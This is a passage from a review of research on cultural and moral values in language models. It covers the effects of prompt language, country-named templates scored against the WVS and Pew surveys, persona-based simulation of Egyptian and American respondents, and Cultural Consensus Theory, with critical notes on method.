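Arora and colleagues had to treat the language of a question and the culture it is about as the same thing, but researchers can separate them with chatbots. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 Hofstede and WVS questions to ten chatbots in 11 languages, each paired with one country. In some prompts they asked the model only to answer as a human, and in others to answer as a person of a specific nationality, such as Brazilian or Iranian. Without the instruction to answer as a human, GPT-4 sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes not important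 at all, explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure time.

Switching the language changed the answers about as much as naming a culture did. But naming the culture brought them closer to those of the people concerned. These are the correlations with Hofstede's scores across countries, averaged over the ten models, for four of the six dimensions:

| Prompt | Individualism | Indulgence | Long-term orientation | Masculinity |
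|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| English, culture named | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Asking in English for Iranian answers worked best on all four dimensions. Across both surveys, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that when a prompt already named a culture, also using the local language brought no benefit. Citing Kharchenko and colleagues, they suggest that much of what models have learned about other cultures may be in English and from an outsider's perspective. This might also explain some of the stereotypes, such as a Llama model several times beginning with "Comrade" when asked to answer as a Russian.

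Other studies also found that language has an effect, but the effect differed between models and studies. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), prompts in a user's native language made Claude's answers more collectivist than English prompts that named the same country, while Gemini's answers moved towards individual autonomy. Stating the country had a large effect on all three models in the study, and a stronger one than language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) repeated its English experiment in local languages for 16 societies. Using local languages sometimes increased the differences that models predicted between societies, but it did not consistently make the predictions more accurate.

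In another large experiment, on political topics, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026, *Clash of Languages*) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages in response to prompts in 16 languages. For each of 14 topics, such as immigration or AI regulation, a model wrote passages in favour, passages against and neutral passages. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. This avoids imposing a Western left-right scale, because each model supplies its own two extremes.

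The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. Switching languages will therefore usually change the answers more than switching from one company's chatbot to another's. No language was consistently more conservative or progressive. Arabic and Japanese were furthest apart on democracy but close on other topics. But systematic variation made up only 12% of all variation. The rest came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer doesn't reliably show a model's position in any language.

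Amayuelas and colleagues then ran into the same difficulty as Arora and colleagues. They compared the neutral points with WVS answers and found no significant correlation on any of the 11 topics. With 16 languages, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and more after correcting for the number of tests, so they rightly say only that they detected no match. The 11 models also shared a pattern, since the average of ten predicted the eleventh fairly well. But all the models had received the same translated phrases, and Amayuelas and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of their wording in it.

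### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be in a different language from the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two languages separately. The study used 847 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged each dilemma in English and in Chinese, reasoning once in each language for each version.

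On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of reasoning shifted the share of "you were wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. Most models were more lenient when they worked entirely in Chinese than when they worked entirely in English.

Changing the dilemma's language and changing the reasoning language flipped roughly equal numbers of individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language flipped more verdicts in seven of the nine models, four of them by a wide margin. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that reasoning language matters twice as much. Changing the dilemma's language probably pushes verdicts in both directions, so many changes cancel out, whereas changing the reasoning language tends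 to push them the same way.

The experiment may also have manipulated more than language. Li and colleagues got models to reason in Chinese with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which describes a kind of person as well as a language. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

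Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as care, loyalty and equality affected each model's verdicts. Their most useful result for the question of values is that the order of importance barely changed between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models judged more gently when reasoning in Chinese, but this suggests that they applied much the same priorities less severely rather than switching to a different set of values. Li and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, so their data can't establish whether Chinese is special.

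### Does fluency bring values with it?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether the problem goes away as models get better at more languages. They used three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They chose language as a proxy for culture because users seldom tell a chatbot their nationality. They had each model generate replies that randomly chosen people might give on a topic, rather than state its own opinion. They then compared the share of generated replies in favour with the share in the WVS and its European counterpart.

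In all four languages, the Gemma models that performed better in the language also matched its speakers' values more closely. For OpenAI's models, this held only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no significant relationship, and in Dutch the more capable models matched Dutch values less well. Three models per family is a small basis for a trend, but enough to show that fluency does not guarantee a match. The best correlations were only around 0.4.

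In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones, and in Danish, three of the six were closer to American values than to Danish ones, even though these languages should be favourable cases because each has most of its speakers in one country. In Portuguese, no model was closer to American values than to those of Portugal and Brazil. Rystrøm and colleagues found that the best predictor of a good match was whether a model gave similar answers when asked repeatedly. This is partly because random variation lowers any correlation, so some apparent failures to represent a culture may be inconsistency.

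Language does carry some cultural content. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five small and medium-sized models for advice on 20 ordinary matters in six languages, without mentioning any culture. They translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. For most answers, it chose the culture associated with the language of the original question, though it had only six cultures to choose from, one per language, and may have noticed traces of translation. The advice in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew was also of lower quality. *MSQA* (2026), which tested 21 models on factual questions written in 11 language groups, found that models with strong multilingual performance can still have large gaps in their knowledge of local culture.

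A model can set its advice in India without making Indian moral judgments. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the majority of those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Different people judged the dilemmas in each language, and some groups may have agreed among themselves less than others, which would make their majority harder to predict. But if models took on the moral views of Hindi speakers when using Hindi, their agreement with speakers should not be lowest in that language.

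## Country as a stand-in for culture: moral norms in English-language models

A researcher who uses country as the proxy can keep the prompt in English and name the country in it. This avoids translation and makes it easy to cover 55 countries instead of 13. It also means that an English-language model can complete a sentence about divorce in Jordan only from what people have written about Jordan in English. Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu ran the best-known study of this kind in 2023, extending an earlier method that did not involve countries.

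### A line from wrong to right

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral norms in the internal states of BERT. They used Sentence-BERT, a version that turns each sentence into a list of about a thousand numbers. These numbers are the sentence's coordinates in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together.

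The team chose 54 verbs, some positive (smile, congratulate), some negative (kill, steal) and some neutral (go, dream). They put each verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the ten resulting points. Then they applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. The templates were the same for every verb, so the variation came from the verbs, which differed mainly in how good or bad they were. The team called the result the moral direction. If *m* is this direction and *u* is the point for some new phrase, the phrase's score is

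score = u · m,

which measures how far along the line the phrase falls. Dividing by the size of the most extreme score, for "killing people", puts the scores between −1 and 1.

To check the scores, 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 online workers in ten countries answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I kill time?". BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the first group's answers and 0.79 with the second's. Some examples:

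| Action | BERT | Darmstadt | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The result depended partly on the choice of verbs. The moral direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation among them, and when the team picked verbs at random, the main direction correlated moderately at best with human answers. Still, nobody had trained BERT on the ratings, and it could tell "killing time" from "killing people", which a list of bad verbs could not do.

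The method gives each phrase a single score, as if everyone shared one morality. The two groups of raters differed by 0.8 on eating meat and by 0.7 on having a gun for self-defence, so no single score could match both groups. Schramowski and colleagues point out that BERT learned mainly from English books and English Wikipedia and may mostly reflect English-speaking cultures.

### The same line in five languages

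Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested whether the moral direction varies with language. They translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, and computed a direction for each language in XLM-R, which Arora and colleagues had tested with survey questions. They also used a single-language model for each language. The unmodified XLM-R gave almost random scores, so they first trained it and the single-language models to represent whole sentences.

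XLM-R's scores correlated with the online workers' answers at 0.86 in English and Chinese, 0.81 in German, 0.77 in Arabic and 0.74 in Czech. All five correlations used the same human answers, given by people responding in English. A high correlation in Arabic could therefore mean that Arabic speakers share these norms, as they surely do about killing people, or that the model applies English-language norms to Arabic. The ratings included no group of Arabic or Czech speakers whose answers could distinguish between these explanations.

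German and Chinese scores agreed more closely with English scores inside XLM-R than across the single-language models, which is some evidence of English influence. Another version of XLM-R, trained to give a sentence and its translations matching representations, produced nearly identical scores in all the languages. That training is useful for translation and search, but it may remove whatever moral differences the model had picked up.

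To test for real cultural differences, Hämmerl and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to considerations such as care, fairness and loyalty. None of the models reproduced the average pattern of answers from people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. The human samples were a weak basis for comparison because most respondents were educated and left-leaning, and because in the three Western countries individuals differed more from one another than the national averages did.

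The models also made cruder mistakes. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" (pure poison) a score of 0.65, probably because of the English word "gift". It also gave "I'll strangle you!" 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. A score difference between two languages can therefore come from a vocabulary error rather than a cultural difference.

### Adding a country to the prompt

In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu tested Sentence-BERT, three sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They kept the moral direction for Sentence-BERT and used it to score phrases such as "getting a divorce in Jordan". The GPT models predict the next word, so Ramezani and Xu wrote sentences of the form "In [country] [topic] is [judgment]" and compared the probabilities of opposite judgments. They also gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI had already trained the version of GPT-3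 they used, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions, so its results do not come from pre-training alone.

For each pair of opposite judgments the score is

score = log [ P(last word of the positive sentence) / P(last word of the negative sentence) ],

where each probability is conditional on the words before it. The final score is the average over five pairs. The following example uses invented probabilities for "In Jordan getting a divorce is ...":

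| Pair of judgments | Positive | Negative | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| right / wrong | 2% | 1% | 0.69 |
| morally good / morally bad | 3% | 4% | −0.29 |
| ethically right / ethically wrong | 5% | 10% | −0.69 |
| ethical / unethical | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.69 |
| always justifiable / never justifiable | 0.1% | 0.6% | −1.79 |
| **Average** | | | **−0.55** |

By this measure, the model treats divorce in Jordan as somewhat wrong.

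The last pair is flawed because both sentences end in "justifiable", whereas the final words differ in the first four pairs. The formula therefore compares how likely "justifiable" is after "always" with how likely it is after "never", and leaves out how likely the model is to write "always" or "never". "Never justifiable" may simply be a more common phrase in English, whatever the topic. If the model gives "always" a probability of 8% and "never" 1%, the whole phrase "always justifiable" has a probability of 0.008% and "never justifiable" 0.006%. The log-ratio should then be 0.29 instead of −1.79, which would raise the average from −0.55 to −0.14. If the model splits "justifiable" into two tokens, the pair measures even less, because the second token is almost certain to follow the first in both sentences.

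It is unclear how much this affected the results. A preference for "never justifiable" that was the same for all topics and countries would not change the correlation, because it would add a constant to every score. The preference probably varies somewhat, but it affects only one pair in five.

### Moderate correlations, and what produces them

Ramezani and Xu compared the scores with WVS answers on 19 topics in 55 countries and with Pew's 2013 answers on eight topics. They also tested the models on 100 items from the online ratings by Schramowski's team, which they call English moral norms. For the surveys, they ran each test with and without the country's name. These are the correlations:

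| Model | Online ratings | WVS, no country | WVS, country named | Pew, no country | Pew, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Ramezani and Xu conclude that the models know some of the moral norms of different countries, but much less accurately than they know English norms. The first claim seems right, at least for the Pew survey. The second is harder to accept, because the two tests differ in difficulty as well as culture. They acknowledge that the online ratings include many actions that nearly everyone judges alike, such as killing people. The surveys ask about contested matters such as divorce. The label "English" is also loose, since 53 of the raters were in Brazil and 45 in India, compared with 38 in the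 United States.

Naming the country barely helped on the World Values Survey (WVS). GPT-2 large did slightly worse with the country named, and GPT-3's probability score improved only from 0.35 to 0.41. Most of the correlation on the WVS therefore comes from information about which topics people everywhere condemn.

A model's scores can correlate strongly with survey scores even if the model doesn't distinguish between countries. Suppose two countries both rate stealing at −0.9, but one rates divorce at 0.3 and the other at −0.5. A model that gives −0.9 for stealing and −0.1 for divorce in both countries misses the difference between them, yet its correlation with the four survey scores is 0.82. A better test of whether a model captures differences between countries would take one topic at a time and correlate the scores across countries, but the main figures in this line of research pool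 all the topics.

On Pew's questions, naming the country raised GPT-3's multiple-choice correlation from 0.39 to 0.66. One possible reason is that Pew's list has fewer acts that everyone condemns, so the country matters more. Another is that GPT-3's training data included the survey. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, although the scores and country rankings it generated were wrong.

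Another test was whether the models could identify which topics countries disagree about most. For GPT-2 medium, the spread of each topic's scores across countries correlated at 0.73 with the actual spread in the WVS. GPT-3 showed no significant relationship, and its scores implied that countries disagree more about stealing than about abortion.

### Which countries the models got wrong

The models' scores matched survey answers better in rich Western countries than elsewhere, and better in Europe, North America and Oceania than in Africa, Asia and South America. This held when Ramezani and Xu drew equal numbers of countries from each group. The models may do better on Europe partly because its norms resemble North America's. The two continents' average WVS ratings correlate at 0.94, so a model that reproduced only American norms would still match European answers fairly well.

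For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3's probability scores made these acts look more acceptable than people there say they are:

- abortion, euthanasia and suicide
- casual sex
- the death penalty and political violence
- a man beating his wife

For rich Western countries, the models made sex before marriage, homosexuality and divorce look less acceptable than people there say they are. These comparisons are relative because Ramezani and Xu standardised both sets of scores first, so "less acceptable" means that an act stands lower among the model's scores than among the survey's.

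They worry that such errors could lead to stereotyped text about non-Western countries, which is a reasonable fear for wife-beating and political violence. The errors on several other topics could arise simply because the models flatten the differences between countries, without any particular bias against any of them. A model that gave every country roughly the same score would make abortion look too acceptable in strict countries and divorce look too unacceptable in permissive ones, and all the models in the study made both of these errors.

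Flattening does not explain the scores for wife-beating so well, because people in nearly all countries reject it. But Ramezani and Xu list only the acts that the models scored too high outside the rich West and too low within it, so their list does not show whether GPT-3 also scored wife-beating as too acceptable in Sweden. If it did, the problem would be with the topic rather than with how the model represents poorer countries.

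### Training on the answers

Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2 on the surveys themselves, turning individual responses into sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable". They held back some of the data for testing in three ways:

| Held back from WVS training | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 |
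| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 |

GPT-2 predicted opinions well for unseen countries, but it had seen all 19 topics during this training, so it could probably have done fairly well just by learning the world average for each topic. Predicting opinions on unseen topics was harder. The trained model did better than the other models for both Western and other countries, but the gap between the two groups remained.

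GPT-2's correlation with the online ratings fell from 0.80 to about 0.71 after training on the WVS, and to between 0.61 and 0.67 after training on Pew. Ramezani and Xu call this a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of English norms. It could also be ordinary forgetting in a small model after narrow training. They did not train GPT-2 on an equal amount of unrelated text, a comparison that would have helped separate the two explanations.

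### Does the model describe a norm or endorse it?

Someone who writes "In Nigeria homosexuality is wrong" may be reporting what Nigerians believe or giving their own view of what people in Nigeria should not do. A model that predicts the next word learns from both uses, and the probability it assigns to "wrong" combines them. Some of the writers will be Nigerians, and others foreigners who approve or disapprove of the country. Ramezani and Xu concede that they cannot tell whether the models lacked text about other countries' norms or had learned those norms from an English-speaking outsider's perspective.

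GPT-3's correlation with the WVS collapsed with the alternative template, which begins "People in [country] believe", and GPT-2 medium's was −0.26. This template clearly calls for a description, so it should have worked better than the original if the models had stored accurate ones. These results do not prove that the original template measures endorsement, since small models may just handle the longer sentence badly. GPT-3's multiple-choice questions were also about what people in the country believe, and they produced the best Pew result of any model not trained on the surveys.

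Prompts that name a country are best treated as imperfect tests of what a model knows about local norms. They can't establish whether the model should adopt those norms in its own advice.

Agreement with a country's answers also does not show that a model has a similar outlook. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compared answers from PaLM, an older Google model, with WVS answers on whether abortion is ever justifiable. PaLM leaned towards "not justifiable", which put it closer to the American answers than to the Dutch or Nigerian ones. According to the study, restrictive answers in the United States and Nigeria have very different cultural reasons, which a statistical comparison of the answers does not show.

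### Newer models, higher scores

A group at Utrecht University has repeated and extended these tests in three studies. The first, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), tested versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with under a billion parameters. Across the WVS topics, the models' average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.47, while the survey average was −0.58. The models' scores also varied much less between countries than the survey's did. The group concludes that the models are too permissive and understate cultural differences.

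The first conclusion is shaky, because a log-ratio and a survey rating are not on the same scale. "Right" is a very common word with many non-moral uses, so a positive score may not mean approval. The evidence for compression is better, since some of it does not depend on the scale. For example, Qwen and BLOOM placed homosexuality among the topics on which countries agree most, but in both surveys it is one of the two most divisive. When asked directly whether two countries' moral judgments were similar, the models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

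The second study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), covered about 20 models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached correlations of about 0.5 on the WVS and 0.6 to 0.7 on Pew. Two openly available models trained to follow instructions, Gemma with 9 billion parameters and Falcon with 40 billion, did nearly as well. Size alone did not help, as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had correlations of −0.33 on the WVS and −0.60 on Pew, meaning its scores tended to run opposite to people's answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the group asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for a number but scored the openly available models by word probabilities.

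The third study, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), applied both methods to 20 models. Its direct method prompts the model to recall the main norms about a topic in a country, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable "in that culture", and give a score from −1 to 1. The study averaged the scores from five attempts. The prompt is clearly a request for a description, so it avoids most of the ambiguity in the earlier templates.

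Claude 3 Opus reached 0.90 on the WVS, GPT-4o 0.89 and Gemini Pro 0.89. o1-mini, an OpenAI model designed for reasoning, had the lowest result at 0.67, although it scored 0.84 on Pew. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.83 on the WVS and beat Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. Asking for a number gave a higher correlation than using word probabilities for every model on both surveys. The word-probability scores are less trustworthy for models whose companies do not reveal probabilities. For these models, the researchers sampled one token 20 times and counted how often the target appeared, so the method could not distinguish between two opposite words if neither turned up.

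These correlations are much higher than GPT-3's 0.41, but they also pool all topics and countries. *EvalMORAAL* reports no test without country names, so one cannot tell how much of the 0.90 comes from knowledge of countries and how much from knowing that people everywhere condemn terrorism more than divorce. The regional gap also remained. The correlation averaged over the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, with weak results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Part of this gap could be statistical, since correlations tend to be lower where people condemn most of the topics and the ratings are close together.

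The results also vary a great deal between studies of the same model on the same survey:

| Model, correlation with WVS | Ramezani and Xu | *Exploring Cultural Variations* | *EvalMORAAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, word probabilities | 0.21 | 0.01 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B, word probabilities | not tested | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | not tested | 0.50 | 0.89 |

For GPT-4o, the added reasoning and the averaging over five attempts may explain the improvement. Llama's jump from 0.04 to 0.66 is harder to explain. The two studies used slightly different pairs of judgments and treated missing survey answers differently, but that hardly seems enough to account for it. On divisive topics, GPT-2 medium's correlation also changed, from 0.73 in Ramezani and Xu's study to −0.20 when the Utrecht group averaged over both templates and compared variances. Because the results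 depend so much on the procedure, a single correlation is weak evidence about a model.

*EvalMORAAL* includes no model newer than December 2024, so its regional gap may not describe current models. More recent work suggests that flattening persists. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* examines judgments that depend on the situation, such as whether it is appropriate to laugh at a party or at a funeral, rather than contested issues such as abortion. The models predicted smaller differences between societies than there are.

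### Turning a country into one number

All these comparisons require a single score for each country and topic, and the scoring rules affect the result. Ramezani and Xu, like the Utrecht group, count Pew's third answer, "not a moral issue", as 0, halfway between acceptable (1) and unacceptable (−1). France therefore scores −0.35 on extramarital affairs (12% acceptable minus 47% unacceptable). A country where a third of people approve of affairs and two thirds condemn them would get almost the same score, though its people would be divided over something that many French people don't consider a moral question.

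Missing answers also distort country averages. The first two Utrecht studies replaced "don't know" and refusals with 0 on the WVS scale, which runs from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), so someone who declined to answer counted as stricter than someone who said "never". If the people who answer average 4 and a tenth of the sample does not answer, the country's average falls to 3.6. A country where people are reluctant to discuss homosexuality with an interviewer will therefore look more hostile to it than its answers show. *EvalMORAAL* put missing answers at the middle of the scale instead, which pulls every country towards neutral, a problem listed in its limitations section.

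Dropping the missing answers would be simpler, but an average would still hide disagreement within the country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares models with the whole distribution of a country's answers. On that measure, a model that always gives the average Nigerian answer would not be a good match for Nigeria.

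## Individuals as a stand-in for culture: simulated survey respondents in Egypt and the United States

Researchers can avoid national averages by comparing a model with individual survey respondents. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) did this for Egypt and the United States in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They described real WVS participants to a model, told it to answer as each of them, and compared its answers with the participants' own. One of the team works in anthropology, and they acknowledge that hundreds of definitions of culture exist. They treat culture as the diversity of "worldviews and belief systems" among communities, and use the match with respondents as a proxy for how much a model knows about a culture.

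### Building the respondents

Each description, or persona, gives six traits: region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. One persona is a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The WVS had interviewed 1,200 Egyptians and 2,596 Americans. The team kept 303 from each country, pairing each Egyptian with an American who had the same traits apart from region, so that a difference between the countries could not come from one sample being older or richer.

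The pairing excluded Egyptians without an American counterpart. Of the 303 people left in each country, only 7 had a low level of education and only 6 were under 20.

The team chose 30 questions on subjects such as trust, religion, migration and politics. They didn't have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write four versions of each question from a short description. They used a translation program to put these into Arabic, and native speakers corrected the translations. Some versions are poor. One reads "Are you uncertain whether immigration in your country increases the crime rate?", apparently because "hard to say" was one of the answer options. The models answered each version five times for each persona, and the team used the most common answer.

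The four models were all trained to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat were trained mostly on English text, while mT0-XXL was trained on a more even mix of languages. AceGPT-Chat is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training in Arabic and English.

### How close were the answers?

The "hard" score is the percentage of answers that match the respondent's exactly. The "soft" score gives partial credit when the options have an order. If the person chose option *y* out of *k* and the model chose *x*, then

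soft score = 1 − |x − y| / (k − 1).

On a four-point scale, an answer one step away earns 0.67, two steps 0.33, and the opposite end nothing. For unordered options, or when the person answered "don't know", the model gets full credit or none. Before scoring, the team removed every case in which the Egyptian and the matching American had given the same answer, to focus the test on differences between the two countries. These are the soft and hard scores, in per cent:

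| Model | Egypt, asked in English | Egypt, asked in Arabic | US, asked in English | US, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 / 23.4 | 50.2 / 28.6 | 66.0 / 40.2 | 63.8 / 38.4 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 / 28.8 | 49.5 / 30.6 | 54.6 / 29.9 | 51.1 / 25.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 / 25.6 | 44.7 / 23.3 | 63.9 / 37.4 | 62.3 / 36.0 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 / 28.8 | 46.7 / 27.1 | 53.2 / 28.3 | 57.8 / 34.5 |

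All four models matched the Americans better than the Egyptians, with soft scores averaging 59% and 47%. Random guessing among four ordered options would give a hard score of 25% and a soft score between 50% and 67%, depending on the right answer. The chance level for the whole test is unclear because the questions differ in their options, but the Egyptian scores do not look much better than guessing. No model could reach 100%, because two people with the same six traits often disagree.

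### Prompt language and training language

Asking in Arabic raised the soft score for Egypt by about 3 points for GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat and by 1.5 for mT0-XXL, but lowered it by 3 for LLaMA-2-Chat. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that models reflect a country's culture better when asked in its main language, provided they were trained on enough text in that language.

This effect comes partly from the filtering. When the team put back the cases in which the paired respondents agreed, GPT-3.5's soft gain from Arabic shrank from 3.1 points to 0.8, and mT0-XXL did slightly better on Egypt when prompted in English. Only AceGPT-Chat kept its full gain, although GPT-3.5's exact-match score was still 2.8 points higher in Arabic. The prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not use in everyday conversation, and the team expects Egyptian dialect would work better in a model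 trained on enough of it.

The clearest evidence on training language comes from comparing LLaMA-2-Chat with AceGPT-Chat, which is the same model with extra training. Averaged over both prompt languages, the soft score for Egypt rose from 46.3% to 47.8%, while the score for the United States fell from 63.1% to 52.8%. The gap between the countries narrowed from 17 points to 5 mainly because the model got worse at imitating Americans. The team suggests that the model lost some of its information about American culture. Its answers also became less consistent across versions of the same English question, so part of the fall may have little to do with culture.

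mT0-XXL fit the hypothesis badly, since it matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. The team attributes this to models of limited size doing worse in each language when they have to cover many.

### Who was hardest to simulate?

Averaged over models, languages and countries, the match was worst for people of lower class and lower education. It was also worse for women than for men and for younger people than for older ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues had predicted lower scores for people with little presence online. That explanation is plausible for class and education, though the evidence is thin, with seven people of low education per country. It is a poor explanation for the age gap, since young people are well represented online.

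They then tried to improve the weak results with what they call anthropological prompting. Before the persona, the prompt sets out seven considerations from anthropology:

- insiders and outsiders see a question differently (the "emic" and "etic" perspectives)
- cultural context, including language and kinship networks
- individual values and personal experience
- income, wealth and class
- no culture is better than another
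- age and place
- people respond to the exact phrasing of a question

The model writes a paragraph of reasoning based on these points and then picks an option. For GPT-3.5 answering as Egyptians in English, the soft score rose from 48.3% to 51.0% and the hard score from 24.4% to 28.4%, even though this method used one answer per question and the ordinary prompt used a majority vote over five. Scores also became more even across classes and education levels.

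The gain is about the same size as the one GPT-3.5 got from switching to Arabic. However, the new prompt both supplied anthropological advice and had the model reason before answering. Testing whether the anthropology helped would require comparing this prompt with one that only asks for reasoning.

### Do class and education have anything to do with culture?

The main advantage of this proxy is that it allows for variation within a country. A model could score well on average for Egypt and still misjudge poor Egyptians, and only a comparison by persona would reveal the error.

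Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that the approach "goes astray" because what a group regards as its culture is usually unrelated to its members' class or education. Their example is fado, which Portuguese people enjoy whatever their schooling. They also object to naming the country in a question, since people talking to a chatbot rarely do so.

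They are right about fado, but the argument is weaker for values. In Pew's Mexican data, for example, disapproval of marijuana was far more common among people with little schooling. AlKhamissi and colleagues use social class to describe the person whose answers they want to predict, and do not claim that a class is a culture.

Branco and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves out disagreement. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote candidate questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was, and 327 made it into the final test. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context. This is a good test of common knowledge and of whether a model uses it unprompted, but it excludes any question on which Portuguese people are divided.

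The disagreement is about whether a culture consists only of what its members share or also includes how they differ. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses separate prompts for the two, one to elicit values and norms "widely shared" in a culture and one to have the model simulate a single respondent with a given demographic profile.

### Testing whether a group shares a culture

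Cultural Consensus Theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed in 1986, offers a way to check how much the members of a group share. According to *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), the theory sets out when agreement between people can indicate knowledge, much as courts rely on the agreement of a jury. It assumes that people answer independently, that the questions concern one topic, and that a single set of shared answers lies behind the responses. A researcher can test the last assumption:

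1. Put the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question.
2. Correlate every pair of people across the questions.
3. Break the resulting grid of correlations down into separate patterns of agreement. Each pattern has an eigenvalue (λ), which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. By a common rule, the group has a consensus if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody's answers run against the main pattern.
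4. Give each person a "competence" score, *c*, for how closely they follow the main pattern.
5. Estimate the group's answer to each question as an average weighted by competence.

Suppose four people rate how acceptable four things are, from 1 (never) to 4 (always). The figures are invented:

| | Dodging a fare | Cheating on taxes | Divorce | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
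| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dan | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Ana's answers correlate at 0.8 with both Ben's and Carla's, and Ben's correlate at 0.6 with Carla's. Dan's correlate at 0.4 with Ben's and Carla's and at 0 with Ana's. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0. The largest is only 2.6 times the second, so the group narrowly fails the test. Without Dan, the ratio is 6.2 and the other three pass easily.

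If one includes all four anyway, Ana, Ben and Carla each get a competence of 1 and Dan gets 0.5. The group's answer on divorce is (3 + 4 + 3 + 0.5 × 4) / 3.5, or about 3.4.

The method is appealing because it can show that a group has no consensus, whereas one can calculate an average for any set of people, even those with nothing in common. But correlation ignores how strict people are overall, so the test can find a consensus among people who disagree about how much to permit. The result also depends on the topic, since people who agree about family life may not agree about the army.

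### Language models as members of the group

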